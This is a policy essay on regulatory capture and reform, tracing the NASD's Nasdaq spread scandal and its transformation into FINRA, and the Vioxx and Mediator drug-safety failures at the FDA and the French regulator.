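American stockbrokers fund their own regulator, as American thrifts did before Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. Since 2007 that regulator has been the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private corporation that oversees more than 3,000 firms. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), was disgraced in the 1990s for ignoring signs that powerful members were keeping the cost of trading shares artificially high. The federal government made the NASD reform rather than abolishing it. In 2026, some people proposed a body like FINRA for AI.

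### How brokers police themselves

A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry funds to police its own members, usually under a government agency's supervision. The NASD began in 1939, a year after Congress authorised such associations to oversee share trading outside the stock exchanges. A firm that sells shares to the public generally has to join, pay fees and follow the association's rules. The association inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them.

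The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises the association. It approves most of the association's rules, hears appeals from firms the association has punished, and can punish the association itself. Before 1975, the SEC could do little about a negligent association except write new rules or cancel its registration, so it rarely acted. Congress gave it less drastic options that year.

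In its report on the scandal, the SEC (1996) gave the usual arguments for self-regulation, which are that members know their business better than officials do, save the government money, and can hold one another to higher standards than the law requires. The danger is that members will protect one another instead. The NASD also had a conflict of interest like those in British food regulation and Japanese nuclear power. It owned Nasdaq, the country's second-largest stock market, so it was policing Nasdaq's dealers while competing with the New York Stock Exchange to attract companies.

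Until April 1996, member firms held a majority on the NASD's board. Local committees of members decided which firms could join, which to charge with breaking the rules, and whether those charged were guilty, so a dealer could be judging a competitor.

### The missing price quotes

American share prices then moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. On Nasdaq, dealers known as market makers each posted a bid, the price at which they would buy a share, and a higher ask, the price at which they would sell one. Nasdaq displayed the highest bid and the lowest ask from any dealer. The gap between the two, called the inside spread, was a cost to investors because small orders usually traded at those prices.

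*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted prices that ended in an odd number of eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. An example adapted from the SEC's report shows why this mattered.

| Dealer | Bid | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| A | $20.00 | $20.75 |
| B | $20.25 | $21.00 |
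| C | $20.50 | $21.25 |

The best bid is C's $20.50 and the best ask is A's $20.75, so the inside spread is 25 cents. If A lowered both its prices by an eighth, it would sell at $20.625 and the inside spread would halve to 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them at the displayed prices would then lose $125 instead of $250. But $20.625 is an odd eighth ($20⅝), so the spread cannot narrow to 12.5 cents as long as every dealer avoids odd eighths.

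Christie and Schultz suspected implicit collusion among dealers, and newspapers reported their findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May, and that average spreads fell by nearly half. The publicity may not have been the only cause, because an NASD executive had urged dealers at a meeting three days earlier to narrow their spreads.

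### The dispute over collusion

Many economists, including the Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of academics, doubted that dozens of competing dealers could sustain such an agreement. The main rival explanation was that Nasdaq shares were expensive to deal in, so spreads would be wide even if dealers competed without colluding. People who quote wide spreads tend to choose rounder numbers.

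Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, tested this explanation on 472 shares that had moved from Nasdaq to the New York or American stock exchange. He measured how far the prices investors paid were from the midpoint between the best bid and ask. After the move, the average distance fell from 25 cents to 7 cents for shares in which dealers had avoided odd eighths, and from 11 cents to 7 cents for the others. If the first group had been inherently more expensive to deal in, it should have stayed more expensive on the new exchange.

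In *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, Benston (2007) objected that many shares in the second group already had spreads close to the minimum of an eighth, so those spreads had little room to fall. When he removed these shares and a few with very wide spreads, the difference disappeared and even reversed. The Journal of Financial Economics rejected his paper. Both men had connections to the dispute. Barclay advised investors who were suing the dealers, and the NASD had hired Benston in 1995 to review the original research.

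The SEC had better evidence than either of them. Its staff reviewed thousands of hours of recorded telephone calls and questioned traders under oath. Traders described a convention they had learned from senior colleagues. Those who narrowed the spread got calls of complaint, and some dealers refused to trade with them. The SEC also looked at Instinet, a private, anonymous trading system whose prices did not affect what the public paid. There the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same shares, which a natural preference for round numbers can't easily explain.

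Benston pointed out that the SEC had not said how common the incriminating calls were, and neither the SEC nor the Justice Department found an explicit agreement among all the dealers. There is strong evidence that a convention existed and that some dealers enforced it, but its cost to investors is less certain.

### What the NASD knew

The NASD had heard about the convention four years before the study. In June 1990 its Trading Committee, which consisted largely of market makers, discussed complaints about wide spreads. One member called the convention an "ethic", and two others said anyone who broke it could expect telephone calls. The committee left the matter to a dealers' trade association. In 1992 a senior executive described the peer pressure in a memo and recommended that the NASD protect dealers who offered better prices. The NASD's top managers received the memo but did not investigate.

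The NASD worried about wide spreads (the gaps between dealers' bid and ask prices) mainly because companies might move their listings to the New York Stock Exchange. One of its remedies probably made the problem worse. Its "excess spread" rule limited each dealer's spread in a share to 125 per cent of the average of the three narrowest spreads in that share. A dealer who narrowed its spread could therefore force its rivals to narrow theirs, which gave the rivals another reason to stop it from doing so.

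Enforcement was also lopsided. The NASD pursued firms that heavily used an automatic system for small orders, which market makers disliked. It was much less interested in market makers who refused to trade at their own posted prices. It brought two such cases against the larger firms in 1991, two in 1992 and none in 1993, then 13 in 1995 after it learned that the SEC was concerned. NASD managers asked member firms to rate individual inspectors, as part of a policy of "customer service".

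A 1963 SEC study of share trading outside the exchanges had already described similar conduct, with dealers failing to honour their quotes, sharing information about customers and blackballing others.

### The Rudman committee and the SEC

In November 1994 the NASD's board appointed a committee under Warren Rudman, a former senator, to review how the association was run. Its terms of reference excluded the matters the SEC was investigating. It reported in September 1995, and FINRA still publishes its conclusions as *Rudman Committee Releases Summary Of Conclusions And Recommendations* (1995). The committee thought the NASD had done its job "professionally and reasonably", and it rejected the claim that market makers controlled the association. But it found that the NASD's structure blurred the line between regulating brokers and running Nasdaq, which harmed both.

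Rudman's committee recommended a separate subsidiary for regulation, with members of the public filling half the seats on its board and a majority of those on the parent's. It refused to recommend a complete separation from Nasdaq, partly because, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported, the market might lose "industry expertise".

The SEC was harsher in August 1996. It found that market makers had unduly influenced the NASD's rules, its admission of new firms and its choice of whom to punish. The evidence meets much of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, because dealers had pushed for rules that served their interests and dominated the committees that decided whom to prosecute. The NASD settled without admitting or denying the main findings, so no court tested them.

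Rudman's committee worked for the association's board and could not investigate the scandal itself, whereas the SEC could compel dealers to hand over their tapes. The committee's diagnosis was milder than the SEC's, but its proposals supplied much of the remedy, and the SEC built on Rudman's structure instead of designing its own.

### The remedies

The NASD had already begun to reorganise. In early 1996 it created NASD Regulation to police brokers and a second subsidiary to run Nasdaq. In its settlement order, the SEC (1996) censured the association and imposed 14 commitments that made the reforms harder to abandon.

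People from outside the industry had to fill at least half the seats on the main board, the boards of the regulatory subsidiaries and six important committees. The staff alone would decide what to investigate and prosecute. Committees of a firm's competitors could no longer decide whether to charge or admit it. Experienced lawyers would preside over disciplinary hearings, although industry members still formed the majority of each panel.

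The NASD also agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance, inspections and enforcement, and in return the SEC did not seek a fine. Part of the money was for an audit trail that would track each order from the moment a customer placed it. Inspectors had previously compared small samples of hand-stamped order tickets with the times firms reported for their trades. The audit trail would let them reconstruct trading across the whole market.

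The order required an independent consultant to review progress after six months and then annually for three years, with the findings going to the SEC. In his final report the consultant, Fredrick Werblow, complained that the NASD still had too few public members. The NASD was counting outside directors of brokerage firms as members of the public, although the SEC had said in 1997 that they belonged to the industry. The reviews exposed this evasion, but the order required no further reviews after the final report.

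The Justice Department separately settled with 24 dealers, which had to record and monitor some of their traders' calls. Dealers paid more than $900 million to settle investors' lawsuits.

### Why trading became cheaper

On 20 January 1997 the SEC began to phase in new trading rules, which addressed the problem more directly than the new boards did. Dealers now had to display a customer's order if its price was better than their own. They also had to give the public access to any better prices they offered on private systems such as Instinet. In the example above, a customer's order to sell at $20.625 would now appear on the screen and halve the spread, even if every dealer still avoided odd eighths.

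Barclay, Christie and three colleagues found in *Effects of Market Reform on the Trading Costs and Depths of Nasdaq Stocks* (1999) that spreads fell by about 30 per cent in the first shares to come under the rules. The researchers had an interest in showing that the old spreads were excessive, but the timing supports their finding. The SEC applied the rules to one group of shares after another. The NASD's new board took charge of the whole market at once, so the board's reform cannot explain why costs fell in particular shares when the rules reached them.

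Most of the measured saving to investors probably came from the SEC's rules rather than the association's governance reform. The governance reform may have helped make dealers obey those rules, but nobody has isolated that effect. Publicity had already narrowed some spreads in 1994, before either reform. Nasdaq's move to quoting in sixteenths in June 1997 and the American markets' switch to cents in 2001 also contributed to later falls in spreads.

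### From the NASD to FINRA

The compromise over Nasdaq did not last. In February 2005 the SEC reported that Nasdaq had failed to pass on possible misconduct that its own staff had noticed, although it had paid NASD Regulation more than $138 million to police the market in 2002 and 2003. By the end of 2006 the NASD had given up control of Nasdaq, completing the separation that Rudman's committee had refused to recommend.

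In July 2007 the NASD combined with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. Members had to approve the change, which ended each firm's right to vote for every elected seat on the board. The NASD promised each firm $35,000 from the expected savings. Some small firms sued, alleging that the association had misled them about how much more it could have paid, but an appeals court ruled in 2011 that the association was immune from the suit. That immunity protects a regulator from members who want to punish it through the courts, but it also means that the SEC has to do more to hold FINRA to account.

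### Madoff and Stanford

In December 2008 Bernard Madoff admitted to running an enormous Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. He had been chairman of Nasdaq and served on the NASD's board. In February 2009 the SEC accused Allen Stanford of a fraud that eventually came to about $7 billion. Both men controlled brokerage firms that FINRA and the NASD had inspected.

FINRA asked a committee from its board to find out what had gone wrong. The committee, led by Charles Bowsher, a former head of Congress's audit office, reported in 2009 that FINRA had received credible warnings about Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Staff had hesitated to act partly because they doubted that the offshore bank certificates Stanford sold counted as securities under American law. Madoff ran his fraud through an investment advice business outside FINRA's remit,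 but inspectors had still come across facts they should have pursued. FINRA set up a fraud detection office in 2009.

This was a serious failure but not quite a relapse, because the committee blamed narrow thinking about jurisdiction and poor handling of tips, not favours to powerful members. British regulators made a similar mistake with London Capital & Finance. The SEC, a government agency, did no better. Its inspector general found that it had received detailed complaints about Madoff for 16 years and that its Texas office had suspected Stanford since 1997.

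### Supervising the supervisor

In 2017 the Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association, whose lawyers represent investors against brokers, argued that too many of the public members on FINRA's board had ties to the financial industry. Werblow had earlier made much the same complaint about the NASD. Reserving board seats for the public achieves little if the regulator can define "public" loosely enough to include people with such ties.

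The Dodd–Frank Act requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to examine the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. Its first report, in 2012, found that the SEC had concentrated on FINRA's inspections and enforcement and paid little or no attention to its governance and executive pay. These were among the areas where industry members might have the most influence.

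The SEC was nevertheless essential to the recovery. The NASD had the facts in 1990 and did nothing until outsiders forced it to act. Academics exposed the pattern and journalists spread the news, but only the government could obtain the tapes and impose binding commitments. However, the SEC had supervised the NASD throughout and had not stopped the convention either. An agency that supervises a self-regulator seems much better at repairing a failure that is already public than at finding one.

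### Challenges to FINRA's legal status

FINRA's opponents argue that if it is really part of the government, the Constitution controls how its leaders are appointed and who can remove them. They also argue that if it is private, it may not exercise government power without enough supervision, a principle lawyers call private nondelegation.

Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm that FINRA tried to expel, has taken these arguments furthest. A federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, but did not decide whether the government must appoint FINRA's leaders (Sidley, *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update*, 2024). One judge wanted to go further, arguing that investigating and prosecuting firms is executive power, which only accountable officers may exercise (Shumaker, *FINRA Under Fire*). The Supreme Court declined to hear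 the case in 2025, after the Justice Department called it an "especially poor vehicle for review" (Venable, *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority*, 2025).

In April 2026 district judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's complaint. She held that FINRA is a private entity, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine also claimed a right to a jury trial before FINRA could penalise it, but she ruled that only an appeals court could hear that claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

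The lack of juries may be the more serious threat. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose fines for fraud in its own hearings, because defendants were entitled to a jury. In 2026 another appeals court ruled against Eric Smith, a company owner who argued that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. But the judges also questioned the lack of juries, which could affect both FINRA and the SEC, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

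In March 2026 a North Carolina court dismissed as too late a challenge by Frank Black, a broker whom FINRA had barred for life. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing* (2026) presents the ruling as agreement that FINRA's structure is unlawful. However, the foundation represented Black, and the court left FINRA's powers intact.

These cases make FINRA more dependent on the SEC. Close SEC supervision is FINRA's best answer to the nondelegation argument, and the Alpine ruling already requires the SEC to review an expulsion before it takes effect. Yet *Trump v. Slaughter* probably allows a president to dismiss SEC commissioners at will, so FINRA's legal safety depends on an agency that has become less independent.

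### Recovery on the four measures

After 1996, the regulator's surveillance improved and trading became much cheaper, though the lower costs were mostly due to the SEC's rules. The Madoff and Stanford frauds showed that a regulator with more staff and money could still ignore good warnings.

FINRA is more independent of the dealers than the NASD was. Its staff choose whom to prosecute, and it no longer owns the stock market where those dealers trade. Industry funding has not prevented this improvement, perhaps because most brokers cannot take their fees to a rival regulator, as Countrywide could. The definition of a public board member remains a weak point.

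The evidence on whether investors' trust recovered is poor. In the NASD's own 1993 survey, some large investors said they traded elsewhere partly because they feared collusion, but there is no comparable survey from after the reforms. Cheaper trading attracted business whether or not investors thought better of the regulator.

The separation of regulation from the market has lasted and become more complete over 30 years. FINRA's authority to punish firms is less secure, and courts could still require changes that neither the industry nor the SEC has chosen.

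## Drug regulators after Vioxx and Mediator

Congress kept the American drug regulator after the painkiller Vioxx turned out to cause heart attacks, much as the SEC had kept the stockbrokers' regulator in the 1990s. France replaced its agency after a similar scandal over a diabetes drug, Mediator. In both countries, the regulator had received evidence of harm for years while the drug stayed on sale.

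### The evidence against Vioxx

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines can go on sale in the United States and monitors them afterwards. In May 1999 it approved Vioxx, Merck's drug for arthritis and other pain. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach bleeding because they block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach lining. Vioxx mainly blocked the other, so Merck expected it to do less harm to the stomach.

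Signs of danger to the heart appeared early. Most of the figures below come from *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, in which a scientist from the FDA's Office of Drug Safety described the evidence to a Senate committee.

| Date | Study | Heart risk with Vioxx |
|---|---|---|
| Before approval | Study 090, a Merck trial | Nearly 7 times as high at a low dose |
| November 2000 | VIGOR, a Merck trial against naproxen | 5 times as high at a high dose |
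| 2002 | Large study of patients in ordinary care | Twice as high at a high dose |
| March 2004 | Another such study, comparing Vioxx with its rival Celebrex | Higher at both doses |
| August 2004 | Graham's own study, also against Celebrex | 3.7 times as high at a high dose, 1.5 times at a low dose |
| September 2004 | APPROVe, a Merck trial against a placebo | About twice as high |

Study 090 was small and short, so its figure rested on a handful of cases. VIGOR was harder to dismiss. Merck argued that Vioxx was safe and that naproxen had protected the hearts of the patients who took it instead. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. But VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not test Merck's explanation directly. APPROVe had one because Merck designed it to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the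 bowel. Merck stopped APPROVe early and withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

### Why the warning took so long

The FDA's advisers discussed VIGOR in February 2001, and the agency wanted the label to mention the risk, but it could not order a company to change a label. It could ask, and if the company refused, it could try to take the drug off the market. That process was slow and would have deprived patients of a drug that many found useful. The SEC had faced a similar problem with the brokers' association before 1975.

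Merck and the FDA therefore negotiated over the wording until April 2002, about 18 months after the VIGOR results. Even then, the heart risk did not appear in the new label's "Warnings" section. According to Graham, the label did not change how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

Weak powers only partly explain the FDA's handling of Vioxx. In August 2004 the FDA approved the drug for children with rheumatoid arthritis. On 22 September, eight days before Merck withdrew it, senior FDA managers met and saw no safety problem that still needed attention.

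### Graham's testimony

KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* reported that Graham had studied the records of 1.39 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider. He concluded that doctors should not prescribe the high dose of Vioxx. He told the Senate that his managers had pressed him to change this conclusion before a conference. The head of the office that approved new drugs suggested in an email that he revise it because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. Another manager called the study "a scientific rumor".

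Graham's main criticism was that the office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, while the Office of Drug Safety could only try to persuade that office to act. Officials who acted on a new danger might have to admit that they had missed it earlier. This conflict of interest can arise even if nobody wants to help the company. Graham also said that the FDA's drug centre saw the industry as its client, but his evidence fits an agency defending its own past decisions better than it fits Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture.

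Graham also objected to the agency's standard of proof. The FDA normally wants a drug's benefit to pass a statistical test at the 95 per cent level, and he said it demanded the same for evidence of harm before accepting that a drug already on sale was dangerous. Suppose one patient in 200 has a heart attack each year, and a drug raises this risk by half, as Graham found for low-dose Vioxx. A year-long trial would need about 31,000 patients to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase. A smaller trial could easily miss it, and officials could go on treating the drug as safe. Graham wrongly described the 95 per cent level as the probability that a drug is harmful, but his point about the burden of proof doesn't depend on that mistake.

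The FDA's David Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, by applying the risks in Merck's trials to everyone who took the drug. His Kaiser study put the figure at nearly 28,000, which he considered very conservative, so the true number is highly uncertain.

Graham told senators that the country was "virtually defenseless" against another Vioxx. FDA officials defended their record at the same hearing, according to HealthDay (2004). *Early Vioxx Alarms Alleged* (Los Angeles Times, 2004) reported testimony that Merck and the regulators had known of possible heart risks before the drug's approval.

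### The Institute of Medicine's diagnosis

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government on health, to review the whole drug safety system. Graham told the Senate not to expect "anything meaningful or effective" from the review, because earlier reviews had changed little.

The Institute of Medicine's committee reported in 2006 and blamed inadequate funds, cultural and structural problems, and "unclear and insufficient regulatory authorities", according to California Healthline's *IOM Report Recommends Changes at FDA*. In *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), an Institute of Medicine briefing for Congress, the committee said its 25 recommendations were meant to make oversight after approval as strong as oversight before it. Like Rudman's committee on the stockbrokers' regulator, it did not investigate the scandal itself. It did not try to decide whether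 there was a drug safety crisis, and nobody had asked it to examine in depth how the FDA had handled particular drugs.

The committee wanted safety staff to share authority with the office that approved drugs, but did not recommend moving them to a separate agency. It warned that a separate safety centre might become necessary if its proposals did not bring enough change, as Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says* reported. It also proposed giving the FDA's commissioner a six-year term and letting the president dismiss the commissioner only for a stated cause, but Congress did not adopt that proposal.

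### The 2007 law

Congress did adopt many of the others in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007, which gave the FDA several powers it had lacked during the Vioxx negotiations.

- Required studies: the FDA can order a company to investigate a serious risk after a drug is on sale.
- Label changes: a company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain its refusal. After a short period of discussion, the FDA can order the change, so the process should normally take a few months.
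- Risk plans: the FDA can make a company control how people use a drug. For the acne drug isotretinoin, which causes birth defects, patients who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests.
- Fines: the FDA can impose up to $250,000 for a violation and up to $10 million in a single case if the company persists.

The act also required the FDA to build a system for searching the medical records of 100 million people. The system, called Sentinel, leaves the records with insurers and health systems. Each partner converts its data into a common format, runs a program the FDA sends, and generally returns only totals. The FDA can therefore look for dangers nationwide without collecting everyone's records or relying on the manufacturer's figures. Japan's nuclear regulator had no comparable source of data when Chubu Electric chose its own earthquake data.

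Sentinel's pilot soon proved useful. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. The pilot compared new dabigatran users with people starting warfarin, an older blood thinner, and found no sign that the dabigatran users bled more often, but it did not adjust for many differences between the two groups. Graham, who still worked at the FDA, later led a more careful study of 134,000 older patients in Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It found fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran, but more bleeding in the stomach and bowel.

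The FDA used its other powers less consistently. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin et al., 2017) followed 614 studies that the FDA had required, or that companies had promised, in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, about half were complete and a fifth had not begun. In 2013 the health department's inspector general examined 49 risk plans and found that the FDA had judged only seven to be meeting all their goals. Companies often left out information that the FDA had requested, and the agency had no power to punish them for that. But the government sometimes punished companies that broke the plans themselves. In 2017 Novo Nordisk agreed to pay about $58 million after the Justice Department accused its sales staff of playing down a cancer warning that a risk plan required.

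Downing and colleagues (2017) found that 71 of the 222 new drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 had a significant safety problem that emerged after approval, although only three left the market. As with counts of violations, more warnings may simply mean better detection.

### Fees from drug companies

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA to review their products, and in return the agency has promised to meet deadlines. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, and fees supply about two-thirds of the FDA's funding for its work on human drugs. This dependence could give the industry influence over the agency, and proposed levies on AI companies raise the same concern.

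The incentive is weaker than it was for the Office of Thrift Supervision, because a drug company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug and cannot choose another American regulator. The industry influences the FDA mainly by negotiating the agency's performance goals before Congress renews the fees every five years. The early agreements favoured speed. Until 2002 the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale, so the approval side grew faster than the safety side.

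Daniel Carpenter, who co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, studied the FDA's review deadlines with two colleagues in 2008. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to later need serious warnings or leave the market. FDA staff disputed the dates in the data and said the pattern disappeared in their own figures. Carpenter's team corrected some of the data and stood by its conclusion. Downing and colleagues also found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline.

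On the other side, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approvals in the early years of the fees had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, against a loss of at most 56,000 from unsafe drugs. Congress's auditors found in 2002 that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons had risen only slightly, from 3.1 per cent in the eight years before the fees to 3.5 per cent in the eight years after. Withdrawals are so rare that such a comparison could miss a real difference.

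These findings are compatible, because extra money for reviewers may save lives even if rigid deadlines cause some bad decisions. The evidence that deadlines cause harm is stronger than the evidence that companies have bought favourable rulings. One advantage of the five-year renewals is that they force Congress to revisit the FDA's powers, and the 2007 law was one of these renewals.

### Opioids

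The FDA approved the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1995 and allowed a label suggesting that its slow release made abuse less likely. The official who oversaw the review later worked for the manufacturer, Purdue. These events came before the 2007 law, but the agency was slow to use its new powers after the law passed.

In 2012 the FDA introduced a risk plan for long-acting opioids that required manufacturers to offer doctors voluntary training. Researchers who obtained the agency's records found that after five years the FDA could not tell whether the plan had improved prescribing. In 2013 the FDA ordered companies to study the dangers of long-term use, but did not order label changes based on the results until July 2025. It acted more firmly in 2017, when it asked the maker of Opana ER to withdraw that opioid because people were injecting it. Illegally made fentanyl caused most of the later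 deaths in the epidemic, so the FDA is responsible for only part of the toll.

### Aducanumab

The FDA was under pressure to approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which might not work. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. Further data then suggested that a high dose had slowed patients' decline slightly in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted that the favourable trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain.

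The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 on different grounds. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and the agency considered this reasonably likely to help them. Three of the advisers resigned. Congressional investigators later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between Biogen and the FDA in one year, and found that the company and the agency had worked together on the briefing document for the advisers.

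Such close collaboration could produce the shared outlook that Kwak described, but it does not prove capture. Patients' groups had also pleaded for the drug, and some FDA scientists sincerely believed in it. Medicare limited coverage of the drug largely to patients in clinical trials, few people took it, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. Congress responded in December 2022 by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug on this kind of indirect evidence.

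### The FDA's leadership in 2025 and 2026

The president can dismiss the FDA's commissioner at any time, and the commissioner answers to the health secretary. In 2025 the health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. set out to cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs. Marty Makary, the commissioner, resigned in May 2026 after disputes over science and a string of firings and resignations.

President Trump nominated Heidi Overton as the next commissioner but withdrew the nomination in November, when Republican support in the Senate seemed to be weakening. On 30 November the administration named Sara Brenner, a former deputy commissioner and adviser to Kennedy, as acting head. ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) notes that acting heads can usually serve for only about seven months. Democrats will control the Senate from January, and *Sara Brenner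 again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts expect no permanent commissioner before the president's term ends.

The independence of individual decisions is also in doubt. In April 2025 Brenner told vaccine officials to delay a widely expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine. She also helped run a programme that gave faster reviews to drugs the administration favoured, and ABC News reports that outside lawyers have questioned whether it followed the FDA's own standards. Politicians are a more obvious threat to independence here than drug companies. The fixed term proposed by the Institute of Medicine might have given a commissioner some protection, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* the courts would probably not enforce it.

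### American trust in the FDA

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans to rate the FDA since 2009. The figures up to 2024 come from Gallup (2024), and the last two come from *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026).

| Year | Rate the FDA's work excellent or good |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 38% |
| 2013 | 45% |
| 2017 | 46% |
| 2019 | 44% |
| 2021 | 40% |
| 2024 | 34% |
| 2025 | 27% |
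| 2026 | 25% |

The series starts too late to show how much trust the FDA lost over Vioxx. Gaffney (2013), in *Public Warms to FDA in Recent Gallup Poll*, called the rise in ratings between 2009 and 2013 significant, but polls of this size typically have a margin of error of four or five points, so the recovery may have been smaller than it looks. Ratings were already falling before the change of government in 2025.

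The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked Americans whether they were confident that the FDA provides trustworthy information about public health. In August 2026, 59 per cent were confident, down from 73 per cent in September 2024, and the share who were very confident had halved to 11 per cent. Confidence in people's own doctors and nurses hardly changed over the same period, so Americans have not simply lost faith in medicine.

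Much of the distrust seems to concern the people in charge. *Public confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that in February 2026, 67 per cent of Americans were confident in career scientists at the FDA and two other federal health agencies, but only 43 per cent were confident in the agencies' leaders. *One Year In* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, 2026) found that 68 per cent of people said leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health recommendations. A new commissioner might therefore restore some trust fairly quickly, but that trust might last only until the next change of government.

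### Mediator

The French company Servier sold Mediator from 1976 as a treatment for overweight people with diabetes, and many doctors prescribed it for weight loss. About five million people took it. The body converts Mediator into norfenfluramine, which two of Servier's other slimming drugs also produce. Those two drugs left the market worldwide in 1997 because they damaged heart valves. Graham had worked on the evidence against them in the United States.

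Mediator stayed on sale in France for another twelve years. A cardiologist in Marseille reported a case of valve damage in 1999, but the medicines agency, known as Afssaps, did not withdraw the drug. In 2007 Irène Frachon, a lung specialist at a hospital in Brest, began checking whether patients with unexplained heart and lung disease had taken it. She and her colleagues compared 27 patients who had unexplained leaks in a heart valve with 54 similar patients whose leaks had a known cause. Nineteen of the 27 had taken Mediator, against three of the 54. The odds of having taken it were therefore

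(19/8) ÷ (3/51) ≈ 40

times as high in the first group. After the researchers allowed for differences such as weight and diabetes, the ratio was about 17. The study was small, so the exact figure was uncertain, but chance could hardly explain such a gap.

France's public health insurer then checked its records of about a million people with diabetes. Those who had taken Mediator were about three times as likely to be admitted to hospital with leaking heart valves. Afssaps suspended the drug in November 2009. Frachon published a book about the affair in 2010, and Servier went to court to remove the book's subtitle, a question about how many people had died. A later study put the number of deaths from Mediator at about 1,300.

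### A new agency for France

The health minister asked the government's social affairs inspectors to investigate, and they reported about two months later, in January 2011. They concluded that Afssaps could have withdrawn Mediator in 1999. They blamed Servier for disguising what the drug was, but also described Afssaps as slow, with a conflict of interest built into its structure and culture. The agency relied on outside experts who often worked for drug companies, and it tended to give drugs the benefit of the doubt when their safety was uncertain.

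France's parliament passed a reform law in December 2011, and the National Agency for the Safety of Medicines and Health Products (ANSM) replaced Afssaps in May 2012. Drug companies' fees now went to the state, which funded the agency from its own budget. Experts had to declare their interests publicly. Companies had to disclose their agreements with doctors and any gift or other benefit worth €10 or more, and a public database of these disclosures opened in 2014. Goupil and colleagues (2019) used the database to show that family doctors who received no gifts tended to write less expensive prescriptions and, on some measures, better ones, though the study could not establish that the gifts caused the difference.

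In March 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and involuntary manslaughter. It also fined the ANSM €303,000 for manslaughter and injury through negligence, because the new agency had inherited its predecessor's legal responsibilities. The ANSM did not appeal. The court also convicted a former senior official of the old agency over paid work that benefited Servier. Together, the court's decisions and the inspectors' findings are much stronger evidence of improper influence than there was in the Vioxx case, although deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it.

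### New powers or a new body

Each country tried to fix a real weakness. The FDA had lacked the power to order a label change. Afssaps had the power to suspend Mediator but failed to use it, so the French reform sensibly concentrated on money and conflicts of interest.

Replacing the French agency also changed less than it appeared to. The ANSM took over most of the staff and duties of its predecessor, Afssaps, and still both approved medicines and monitored them afterwards. The FDA also kept the two functions together, so neither country adopted the separation that Graham wanted. France had already reorganised its drug regulation twice without preventing the Mediator scandal. It opened its first medicines agency in 1993, after a scandal over HIV-contaminated blood, and absorbed it into Afssaps in 1999.

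The new agency soon ran into trouble too. In 2016 government inspectors criticised both the agency and the manufacturer Sanofi for reacting too slowly to evidence that the epilepsy drug valproate harms unborn children, a failure that had begun under Afssaps. In 2017 thousands of patients complained of side effects after the formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox changed. Neither its manufacturer nor the agency had prepared them well for the change. Judges later placed the ANSM under formal investigation in both cases.

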